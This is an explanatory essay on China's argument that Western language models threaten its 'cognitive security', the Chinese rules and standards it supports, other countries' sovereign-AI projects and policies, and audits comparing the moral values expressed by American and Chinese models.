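# Ideological Bias in Western Language Models and the "Cognitive Security" of Other Countries

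## China's claim that foreign AI threatens cognitive security, and the rules it supports

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese international relations scholars, military academics and writers at Communist Party schools have argued that AI models built in the West carry Western values, and that a country whose people rely on them puts its security at risk. State media repeat parts of this argument. In the same period, Chinese regulators have written rules that require AI services to uphold the Party's official values. Critics abroad reply that such rules protect the Party's hold on power and have little to do with how soundly people think.

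The programs in question are large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and write text. American LLMs include ChatGPT and Claude, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Qwen. Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, partly by having people rate its replies. Values can enter at either stage, through what the collection happens to contain or through what the raters and the company reward.

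Three Chinese terms recur. Cognitive security (认知安全) means the protection of a population's beliefs and judgement from hostile or distorting influence. Ideological security (意识形态安全) means the protection of the official ideology and the Party's leadership from rival ideas. Authors blur these two terms, though they refer to protecting different things, and much of the dispute depends on the difference. The core socialist values are the Party's official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Several of these would also appear on a list of Western values, so the dispute is largely over what they mean and who decides.

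The claim that foreign AI threatens cognitive security rests on four premises: the models carry particular values, those values differ from those of people in the receiving country, using the models changes what people think, and that change harms security. Each premise could be false separately. A model might lean heavily towards American views and still persuade nobody, or it might persuade people of something that does not harm their country.

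Chinese authors also conflate three arguments that rest on different facts: that a model may pick up values from its training data without anyone intending it, that a foreign state may deliberately use a model to exert influence, and that a country may come to depend on technology that others control.

### Values absorbed from training data

Yang (2025), of Zhejiang University's School of Philosophy, argues at length in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* ("The ideological metaphors of generative AI and responses to their concrete risks") that models can absorb ideology without anyone intending it. Yang starts from figures published by Alibaba's research institute, which put English at 59.8 percent of the text on the internet and Chinese at 1.3 percent. Yang argues that a model trained on such text will give answers with a Western-centred structure of meaning, while Marxism, which has little "visibility"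 in the data, becomes marginal. Yang blames the pursuit of profit, which favours whatever already spreads well, and thinks that DeepSeek shares the risk because it belongs to the same family of language technology.

The figure is weaker evidence than Yang suggests. It describes the internet, not any particular model's training data. A language's share of the text also does not show which values a model's answers express, since people all over the world write in English and post-training can move the answers far from the raw data.

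A military version of the claim comes from the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology. In *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Huang and Gu (2024) use ChatGPT as their example and name four routes by which values can enter unnoticed: data feeding, the model's displays of its own weakness, self-optimisation, and the "linguistic landscape", a sociolinguistic term for the language on display around a person. They argue that these values then become fixed through implicit instruction, divisions within knowledge and a loss of contact with practice. They propose three principles in response: keep what is useful and discard the rest, answer tit for tat, and combine several kinds of regulation. The study is descriptive and draws on ethics and the philosophy of technology to judge how opinion might spread, so it offers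 hypotheses about the third link more than evidence for it.

Li (2026), writing from the Party's provincial school in Liaoning, makes the case more sharply in *生成式人工智能可能引发的舆论风险及防范对策* ("Public-opinion risks that generative AI may cause, and countermeasures"). Li argues that technological hegemony produces a new "digital colonization". According to Li, some models lean systematically towards the West, and when users ask in English which country some piece of history belongs to, the answers evade or play down the facts. Li names no model and gives no count of answers. As support, Li cites a Brookings Institution commentary on political bias in ChatGPT and a study from American and Chinese universities that found different political preferences in different models, but a political preference is not the same as loyalty to a country. Li also writes that such answers are *meant* to deepen historical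 divisions and undermine national security, but the article gives no support for this claim about intent.

The most concrete complaint comes from Jiang Cheng, who has labelled training data for ten years. Zhang and Wang (2026) interviewed him for *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* ("Spear and shield in the war over data"), a report for the newspaper *China Youth Daily*. Jiang's team was building a language model for which little text existed. When the team used overseas models on questions about ethnic groups, some of the answers took an ambiguous position, so it sought out official sources and scored its data on grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. The reporters present the episode as a case of ideological "cognitive error", but by Jiang's description the problem was that the answers were equivocal on a subject where the state has a settled position.

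### Models as instruments of a foreign state

Huang and Yao (2023), two scholars at Huaqiao University, argue in *A Reshaped World* that whoever sets a model's algorithms and content preferences holds "discursive power", and that this influence is harder to see than any earlier form. They accept that developers cannot remove all biased material from internet data, but add that bias could also be introduced deliberately. A country that dominates the management of international networks could plant malicious information in the data to give a model an ideological slant. It could also study users' conversations and tailor propaganda to each group, whereas older campaigns sent everyone the same message. The examples of bias they cite are answers that played down the contributions of Black women and belittled certain political figures. These examples show that models can be biased, but not that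 they are slanted against China or that a government planted such a slant.

Jia and Wang (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), focus their analysis on cognitive warfare. Citing NATO, they define it as action that influences, protects or disrupts people's cognition in order to change attitudes and behaviour and gain an advantage. They argue that it works because people are "cognitive misers" who take mental short cuts, such as believing what they hear often and fitting new information to first impressions. LLMs increase the volume of messages. A model can write thousands of variants, and something like natural selection then operates on them. Most disappear, while a few that suit readers of a given nationality, class or education keep circulating. Human propagandists write too few messages for this to happen.

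To demonstrate how a model can produce false news, Jia and Wang had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, write ten false items about the discovery of alien life, each 100 to 200 characters long, with invented institutions and interviews. If the danger is a hostile operator using a model to produce false news in bulk, the model's nationality hardly matters, and keeping American chatbots out of China would not stop the false news.

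They also report an experiment on built-in slant by two other Chinese scholars, Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun. The pair gave ChatGPT summaries of 173 American foreign-policy actions between 1950 and 2024, including sanctions, Security Council vetoes, military interventions and covert operations. They asked it to restate each event and explain the motives, then compared the emotional tone of its output with that of the original account. ChatGPT's versions made the American actions look more legitimate and the opponents look worse. This is evidence for the first link, but it has two weaknesses. Asking for motives invites ChatGPT to repeat the acting government's own justifications. The experiment also did not measure effects on readers, so the further conclusion that such answers lead users to approve of American policy is an inference. Jia and Wang concede that the technology's effect on ideology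 has limits, and they write that Western campaigns to discredit China's official history have achieved less and less over the past decade.

Chinese work offers a theory of how minds change. In *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*, Huang, Zheng and Shang (2023) divide a person's cognition into what the person believes, doubts and has never encountered. An attacker tries to move propositions from one of these categories to another. Huang, Zheng and Shang expect people to hand perception, understanding, learning and finally decisions over to a "digital brain", which would give an attacker more opportunities to influence them at every stage. Their list of dangers covers deepfakes, bias that systems learn from data, and over-reliance, but not a model's country of origin.

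State media have taken the theme of deliberate manipulation furthest. In September 2025 the Xinhua Institute, a think tank of the state news agency, released a report called "Colonization of the Mind" at a forum for media and think tanks from developing countries. According to Xinhua (2025), the report describes an American campaign of ideological infiltration that dates back to the nation's founding. AI appears late and briefly, in the claim that the United States uses its control of internet infrastructure, social media platforms and "AI-powered algorithms" to suppress dissenting voices and amplify friendly ones. This claim concerns feeds and content moderation, and Xinhua's account does not discuss the values inside language models.

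### Dependence on foreign technology

The argument from dependence does not need the first three links. Huang and Yao expect early leaders in AI to set the rules and the research path that latecomers must follow, and to collect most of the gains. A government that gives ChatGPT its documents for help with decisions may also leak them, so that strong countries learn about weak ones without revealing anything in return. These risks would remain even if a foreign model had no detectable slant, because its owner could still withdraw it or read what users type. This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, but it supports building domestic models of any kind and gives no reason to regulate what they say about politics.

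### The rules, from the 2023 draft to 2026

In April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, the Chinese central government published *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which stated that AI-generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values". The draft covered research and development as well as public services. It required a security assessment before launch, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

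Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits, among other things, inciting subversion, harming the nation's image, undermining national unity, promoting ethnic hatred, and spreading false information. Several duties are lighter than in the draft. The draft required each piece of content to reflect the values, while the final clause governs how people provide and use the service. The draft also required providers to ensure the accuracy of their training data, but the final text only requires them to take effective measures to improve it. Penalties under existing laws replaced the draft's specific fines.

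The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so a Chinese laboratory may experiment with an American model. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors may require providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures" against it.

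TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, defines what a security assessment involves in practice. Its technical document of February 2024 became the basis for a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks and sets numerical requirements for them.

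| Step | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Choosing a data source | Reject it if more than 5 percent of a random sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Checking filtered training data | At least 96 percent must pass a manual check of 4,000 items, and 98 percent an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword list for spotting risky content | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Testing the model's answers | At least 2,000 questions across all 31 risks; 90 percent of answers must pass |
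| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of at least 500 |
| Questions the model must answer | A bank of at least 500 |

The 5 and 90 percent thresholds are in the body of the standard, and the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. The translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

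For testers, the standard defines a breach of core socialist values as eight kinds of content, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information and harm to the national image. None of the eight concerns a moral outlook such as individualism, which is what scholars usually mean by Western values. A model must also answer a bank of questions on China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so it cannot pass by refusing to answer whenever politics comes up, and 90 percent of its sampled answers must be free of the listed risks.

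The standard also requires providers who use foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it sets no ratio. "Foreign" here includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. This requirement comes closer than any other rule to addressing Yang's worry about English-heavy data, but the standard does not give that worry as the reason for it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2024) gave a broader official list of dangers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The framework lists "ideological security" under the risks of information content, alongside falsehood, discrimination and leaks of private data. It lists two cognitive risks separately. The first is the "information cocoon", in which personalised services feed people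 more of what they already like. The second is cognitive warfare, under which the framework includes fake news, interference in other countries' affairs, and social media bots that gain the power to set the agenda. The framework also includes the argument from dependence, listing as a supply-chain risk that "certain countries" may cut off chips, software and tools.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It refines the classes of risk and adds graded levels, according to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the Party's focus on information content is unchanged. They see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models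 and about loss of control over AI, a danger the 2024 text listed last.

The changes in 2026 have been incremental. The Interim Measures impose penalties partly through the Cybersecurity Law, and an amendment to that law raised those penalties from 1 January (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). New guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications appeared in May. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped draft the 2025 standard, described them to Zhang and Wang as a "soft constraint". The guidelines stress preventing addiction and "value deviation" among minors, and protecting older people from exclusion and misleading information.

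None of the 2023 draft, the Interim Measures, the requirements of the 2025 standard or the risk classification in the 2024 framework gives the built-in values of foreign models as a reason for regulating. The Interim Measures list their aims as healthy development, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations, and their values clause applies equally to Chinese and American chatbots. The claim that foreign models are a threat comes from scholars and journalists. Zeng (2025), an outside analyst, also links the regulation to a foreign threat. *ChatGPT as a security threat* treats China's regulation of generative AI as a response to the alarm that ChatGPT caused. This interpretation may well be right about the motive, but the regulators did not state it as a reason.

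### Whose security the rules protect

Zeng's analysis also contains the main objection to the fourth link, which is that China's fear is sincere but is a fear for its political order. ChatGPT set off fears in China about technological competition and "ideological and regime security", and the measures that followed aimed to preserve domestic stability while China improved its own models. Zeng sees a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the other. China's response, together with the technical success of DeepSeek, then alarmed the United States.

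Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, goes further and calls information control a core design requirement of Chinese AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing’s ‘Colonization of the Mind’ Narrative* adds that the idea of foreign infiltration can explain away any quarrel within China. One professor of Marxism in Beijing blamed scepticism about traditional Chinese medicine on "American ideological implants". When a marital dispute went viral in 2024, a well-known journalist suggested that commentators who sided with the wife were foreign forces or their dupes. A theory that can explain cases like these is hard to test, and it lets officials treat disagreement as contamination.

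Chinese authors supply some of the best evidence for the objection. Li and colleagues say they want to consolidate the "mainstream value system" and help with "public opinion control". Huang and Yao worry that generative AI weakens the government's authority to guide opinion. Yang proposes making official ideology the main standard for screening data and installing a module for core socialist values in the interface. The 2025 standard treats harm to the national image as a violation and makes no exception for true content, which a rule meant to protect citizens' judgement would need.

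The objection does not apply to every measure, because some protect people and can be justified without a foreign adversary. Of the standard's 31 risks, 23 fall outside the core-values category and deal with discrimination, commercial abuses, personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 framework's concerns about profiling and information cocoons could appear in a European document, and Li, the Party-school author, recommends teaching the public to check sources.

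Chinese officials and scholars reply that every state guards its public sphere. Wang traces this language through official documents. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey one another's laws, and a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies describes "digital sovereignty" as a key to governing AI. Scholars add Western precedents. Huang and Yao cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, and Jia and Wang take their definition of cognitive warfare from an alliance that speaks of defending the mind. This is a sound defence of the right to regulate foreign services, but it does not answer the objection. Italy acted over personal privacy, and a right to regulate does not settle whether a given rule serves the public or the government. The same right also entitles any other country to reject Chinese models, which, according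 to Wang, keep their information controls when used abroad.

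## Other governments and companies that make or answer the claim

Many governments outside China now pay for national language models, often under the label "sovereign AI", meaning AI models, data or computing that a country controls itself. Some officials fear foreign values, as China's scholars do. Others complain that foreign models handle their languages badly, or worry that a foreign supplier will cut off their access.

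### Russia

President Vladimir Putin comes closest to the Chinese claim. In November 2023 he told AI Journey, a conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, that Western search engines and generative models sometimes "ignore and cancel Russian culture". Daily Sabah's *Putin aims to step up AI to fight 'dangerous' Western monopoly* reports his explanation that developers find it convenient to have a machine solve creative tasks using only English-language data. According to Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), he wanted Russian models to draw on the heritage of all civilisations and to rest on traditional values. His complaint is mostly about coverage, which a developer could address by adding Russian books to the training data.

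In his later speeches, Putin also claimed that AI models influence how people think. In November 2025 he said that models can shape "the semantic space of entire countries", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*, and he called for a national task force on homegrown models, as Bryanski (2025) reported in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*. On 26 November 2026 he said that a model trained on alien values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and "shapes their consciousness". Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) ("Putin calls for training AI models on domestic values") adds that he described this as a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking". He also wanted Russia to prove the advantage of its own values, which means promoting them abroad as much as defending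 them at home. In the same speech he separately warned that outsiders could cut off access to AI: they "press a button, and everything stops working", according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) ("Putin: AI must not be used against Russia").

Russia's legislation is milder than the rhetoric behind it. A March 2026 proposal would have restricted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the name of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) traces the proposal's logic to military writing that has treated values as a battlefield since at least 2014, and further back to the Kremlin's response to the 2011 and 2012 protests. According to Kodachigov's *Отборная модель* ("Select model", 2026), by June the government had revised its bill to cover models in the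 state sector and had dropped the idea of a ban.

Putin signed the law in July, according to Goncharuk's (2026) *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* ("Putin signs framework law on AI regulation"). It protects two classes of model, which the legal news agency RAPSI (2026) describes in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* ("State Duma passes law on sovereign and national AI models"). To count as "sovereign", a model must be developed at every stage by a Russian company that can reproduce the whole process. A "national" model may contain foreign components, including another foundation model, if they carry an open licence. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check against Russian law and traditional values. The government will decide where only these models may operate, though systems already in use have until September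 2032 to comply if their data stay in Russia.

The rules for the two classes take effect on 1 March 2027. The law leaves the procedure for the values check to the government, according to the text quoted in Linux.org.ru's report on the law (2026). Vedomosti (2026) reported in *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* ("Digital ministry drafts rules for AI development") that the digital ministry had a package of further documents on large models ready in late November. Lawmakers admitted foreign open models to the "national" class, and so accepted that a Russian company can make a foreign model's values comply. This is hard to reconcile with Putin's warning about models trained on alien values.

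Russian developers have relied on that freedom. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's models, reports that the best open models for Russian were mostly Qwen, Mistral and Russian adaptations of them. *T-pro-it-1.0*, the model card for one such adaptation, describes training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Russian text. Yandex disclosed in February 2025 that it had also started YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen weights. Yandex's *Common instance models* lists DeepSeek and Qwen alongside the company's own models on its cloud service.

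Both leading companies, Sber and Yandex, have since moved towards independence. Sber trained its GigaChat Ultra Preview and Lightning models from scratch, according to Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025), and its later *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* roughly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on several of Sber's tests. In September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026) ("Yandex creates a sovereign language model") describes as free of foreign components. It has 80 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is still an experimental base for a future assistant, as Monakhova explains in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* ("Yandex opens access to its new AI model").

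Two Russian hardliners, former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of the Human Rights Council, accused Russian-made models of liberal bias and a lack of patriotism, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, a hostile but detailed account of the law. If Russian-made models can fail a test of patriotism, the test measures agreement with the official line, and a model's nationality is a poor guide to that agreement.

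### India, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa

Indian officials speak mainly of language, bias in data and strategic autonomy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that an app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand would probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data. He called for unbiased datasets and technology "rooted in local ecosystems". In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Modi is a fascist, and a deputy minister said the answer broke Indian law. The government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a sovereign model and also funds BharatGen, a university consortium led by IIT Bombay. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen presented Param2, which covers 22 Indian languages.

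Gulf states appeal to language, religion and national prestige when they promote their own models. The developers of Jais, from Abu Dhabi, presented it in 2023 as a way to bring generative AI to more than 400 million Arabic speakers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute stressed that it trained Falcon Arabic on text originally written in Arabic, because translated text carries over foreign habits of expression. The makers of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar come closer to an argument about values, because they advertise their models' knowledge of Islam and regional culture. Business writers in the region worry more about access. In *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, published in the Emirati newspaper *The National*, Haefner (2026) complains that too many executives choose a model without asking who ultimately controls it.

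Singapore and Nigeria have backed language models whose justification does not depend on a hostile foreign power. The state-funded programme AI Singapore began SEA-LION in 2023 because Western models served Southeast Asian languages and contexts poorly. Leslie Teo, who led the work, said in 2024 that the team wanted to complement the big models rather than compete with them. Nigeria's government and the Lagos company Awarri released N-ATLaS in September 2025 to handle Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

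Vendors sometimes also make the argument about values. *Western bias in AI could shape how billions of users see world* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the company Chromatics AI names N-ATLaS among the answers to a Western bias that favours individualism and "Anglo-Saxon norms", and warns that such values may shape how under-represented users see the world. Its founder also says the market has neglected "bespoke culture AI", so the company is making a sales pitch along with the warning.

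### Europe and Taiwan

Europeans also make the argument about values, in their case against the United States, an ally. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that models shape "our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that started work in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, promises open models that cover Europe's languages and fit European law and values. Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is the most open of these projects about how its model was made. Its developers published the training data, about 40 percent of which is in languages other than English, and wrote a charter of Swiss principles, such as neutrality and consensus, to guide answers on contested subjects. Outsiders can therefore examine the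 values the developers chose, which they could not do if the standard for "national values" were secret.

In Taiwan, the feared influence is Chinese. In October 2023 a research team at Academia Sinica, the national academy, published a small model that answered some questions as if it were a citizen of the People's Republic, naming Xi Jinping as the national leader. The team had adapted Meta's Llama 2 with data from mainland China, converted into the traditional characters used in Taiwan. It withdrew the model within days. Taiwan's government was already developing TAIDE, a model for Taiwanese usage and public services. In April 2025, according to Global Voices, its foreign ministry circulated an American congressional warning about censorship in DeepSeek. Officials in Taipei thus accept the logic of the Chinese claim while building on American technology, because they object to China's influence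 rather than to foreign origin as such.

### What a borrowed base model means for independence

Training a large model from nothing is expensive, so many national projects download an open one and continue its training on local text.

| Model | Country | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Ultra Preview; Alice AI Foundation LLM | Russia | Trained from scratch |
| T-pro | Russia | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
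| Sarvam-M, 2025 | India | Mistral Small (France) |
| Sarvam 105B; BharatGen Param2 | India | Trained from scratch |
| Jais 2 | UAE | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon Arabic | UAE | Falcon 3 (UAE) |
| ALLaM, 2024 versions | Saudi Arabia | Mostly Llama 2 (US) |
| Fanar 2 | Qatar | Gemma 3 (US) |
| SEA-LION v4 | Singapore | Gemma 3 (US) or Qwen 3 (China) |
| N-ATLaS | Nigeria | Llama 3 (US) |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Trained from scratch |
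| Apertus | Switzerland | Trained from scratch |
| TAIDE | Taiwan | Llama, later Gemma 3 (US) |

A country that builds on a foreign base model has a good deal of control over access. Once the model's files are on local servers, the original developer cannot simply switch it off, although the licence can still limit its use. Google, for example, reserves the right in its Gemma 3 terms to restrict uses that break its rules. The country still depends on foreign companies for the next generation of models, but AI Singapore has shown that it can change suppliers, having used base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

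Borrowing a model is a weaker remedy for anyone worried about values, because local engineers can change how it answers but usually cannot inspect the text it first learned from. They may also miss a slant on subjects they never test. Training from scratch does not remove the problem either. The first Jais learned from more than twice as much English text and code as Arabic text, because good Arabic text is scarce. Yang's reasoning about English-heavy data implies that this Emirati model would also carry Western values.

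### Nvidia's argument for sovereign AI

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, gave these projects their best-known slogan at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Speaking with the UAE's minister for AI before an audience of officials, he said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a nation's data encode its culture, history and common sense, so the nation should process the data itself rather than let others process them and sell the result back.

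The premise about data is plausible, but the conclusion about ownership does not follow. A country can improve how well models cover its language by sharing text with a foreign developer, as Iceland did with OpenAI in 2023, or by adapting an open model at modest cost. Huang's version requires domestic data centres, which mostly run on Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice the previous year's figure. It has also invested in Mistral.

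Nvidia's commercial interest explains why its pitch leaves out the largest remaining dependence, though it does not make the argument wrong. A state that buys Nvidia's hardware to escape American software still needs the US government's permission to get the hardware. Sanctions have already closed that route to Russia. *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026. It also quotes a Sber executive who says there is strong demand for sovereign AI from countries in the Global South that cannot afford to develop their own. Countries that bought it from Sber would be replacing one foreign supplier with another.

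### The case for "democratic AI"

American AI companies answer that the political system behind a model matters more than its nationality. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world must choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian version, with no third option. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that join the coalition.

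The serious argument behind the slogans is that a visible bias people may criticise is less dangerous than a compulsory one, because it can be corrected. Even if every model has some slant, journalists and rival companies in a democracy can legally expose it, and customers can leave. No such pressure exists where the state prescribes the slant and punishes those who publicise it.

The companies have also written policies against pushing their own views, though only tests can show whether the models follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to take an objective point of view by default and never to steer users towards an agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for balanced information on political questions and warns against flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for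 Countries, offers local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and culture. OpenAI's February 2026 statement on localisation allows changes to language and tone but not to facts, and requires the model to tell users when local law makes it leave something out.

Analysts also criticise cultural sovereignty itself for treating a nation as if it held one set of values and its government spoke for everyone in it. Ukraine Crisis Media Center makes this point about Russia, whose values check it regards as automated censorship. The criticism is strong against a state that punishes dissent, but much weaker against Apertus or SEA-LION, whose users are free to choose ChatGPT instead. Not all Western analysts dismiss the fear, however. CEPA's *Russia's New Underpowered Weapon AI* says that "Putin is right to be worried", because ChatGPT, asked in Russian, described the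 colour revolutions in former Soviet states as democratic movements, while Russian media call them coups. A single answer proves little about bias, and an accurate answer can threaten an official narrative as much as a slanted one.

### Washington's own view of ideology in models

Governments and companies that promote democratic AI are also seeking markets and influence. OpenAI's first partner under its programme for countries was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. The US government is open about its competitive aim. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology to allies and for leading open models "founded on American values". It also directs officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

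An executive order of the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies the same concern to American models. It says that developers have built ideology into models at the expense of accuracy, and its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The US government accepts the first premise of the Chinese claim, that models carry particular values, and treats those values as a proper concern of the state. The order's definition of neutrality is itself hardly neutral, because it uses one side's doctrine as the example of bias.

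The order is still much narrower than China's rules. It governs what the government buys, states that Washington should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market, and lets a company comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model. Russia's law also concentrates on official use, but it requires agreement with a state list of values, while the American order is at least nominally neutral. The objection that both sides are competing ideologically is therefore correct, but their methods are not equivalent. An American company that loses a federal contract over its model's politics can still sell the same model to everyone else.

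### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

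For governments worried about access, this was far better evidence than anything in Putin's speeches. It showed that Washington can remove a leading commercial model at short notice, regardless of what its developer wants. It did not support the worry about values, which needs a different remedy. During those nineteen days, ministries that relied on Anthropic's two models lost access to them, even if they had no objection to the models' answers. A ministry that ran Llama or Qwen on its own servers kept its model, including any slant Meta or Alibaba had left in it.

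## Tests of which values and loyalties the models express

Researchers use model audits to find out which values a model expresses in general. In an audit, they ask models a fixed set of questions and measure the slant of the answers. They ask each question many times, because a model can answer differently each time, and they often vary the language or the wording. Many audits use questions from social surveys, so that researchers can compare the models with thousands of people who answered the same questions. In other audits, researchers describe an invented dispute and make the model choose a side. A person or another model has to grade free-text answers.

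Audits measure two kinds of bias that Chinese authors usually treat as one, although a model can have either without the other. Value bias is a model's tendency to express the moral and social values of one population more than another's. Geopolitical bias is its tendency to favour one country over another in disputes between them.

### American moral answers from Chinese models

*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) found that GPT models answered psychological questionnaires most like people from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) found that even when a model was asked to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers still differed from those of people there.

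Most of that early evidence came from American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used two questionnaires to compare ten models from American companies, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe the respondent. The other 19 questions came from the World Values Survey, a large cross-national study, and asked whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. Each model answered in both English and Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona and no persona. The team ran every combination 20 times and averaged the results. The human answers used for comparison came from about 500 people from each country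 for the first questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans for the second.

To compare a model with a person, the team calculated the cosine similarity between their answers, treated as two lists of numbers. A score of 1 means that the two lists follow the same pattern, 0 means no relation, and -1 means opposite patterns. The team first adjusted for any tendency to rate everything high or low, so the score reflects only priorities.

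All twenty models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about .315 for American models and .285 for Chinese ones, or roughly a tenth smaller. On the moral foundations items, the Chinese and American models did not detectably differ.

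Prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona helped little. Matching the language or persona to the respondents raised similarity by about .04 on the World Values Survey items and by less than .02 on the other questionnaire.

A few subjects account for most of the gap. Americans and the models rated care far higher than the Chinese respondents did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models gave, if anything, slightly more accepting answers about homosexuality than American ones.

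This is the best evidence for the second premise of the Chinese claim, that the models' values differ from those of people in the receiving country. But it only covers private morality. The team could not test whether the models share Chinese views of government, because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about political regimes. Five models refused some of the 19 items, so the main comparison excludes them. National averages also describe individuals poorly. On the moral foundations items, the average Chinese profile was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people.

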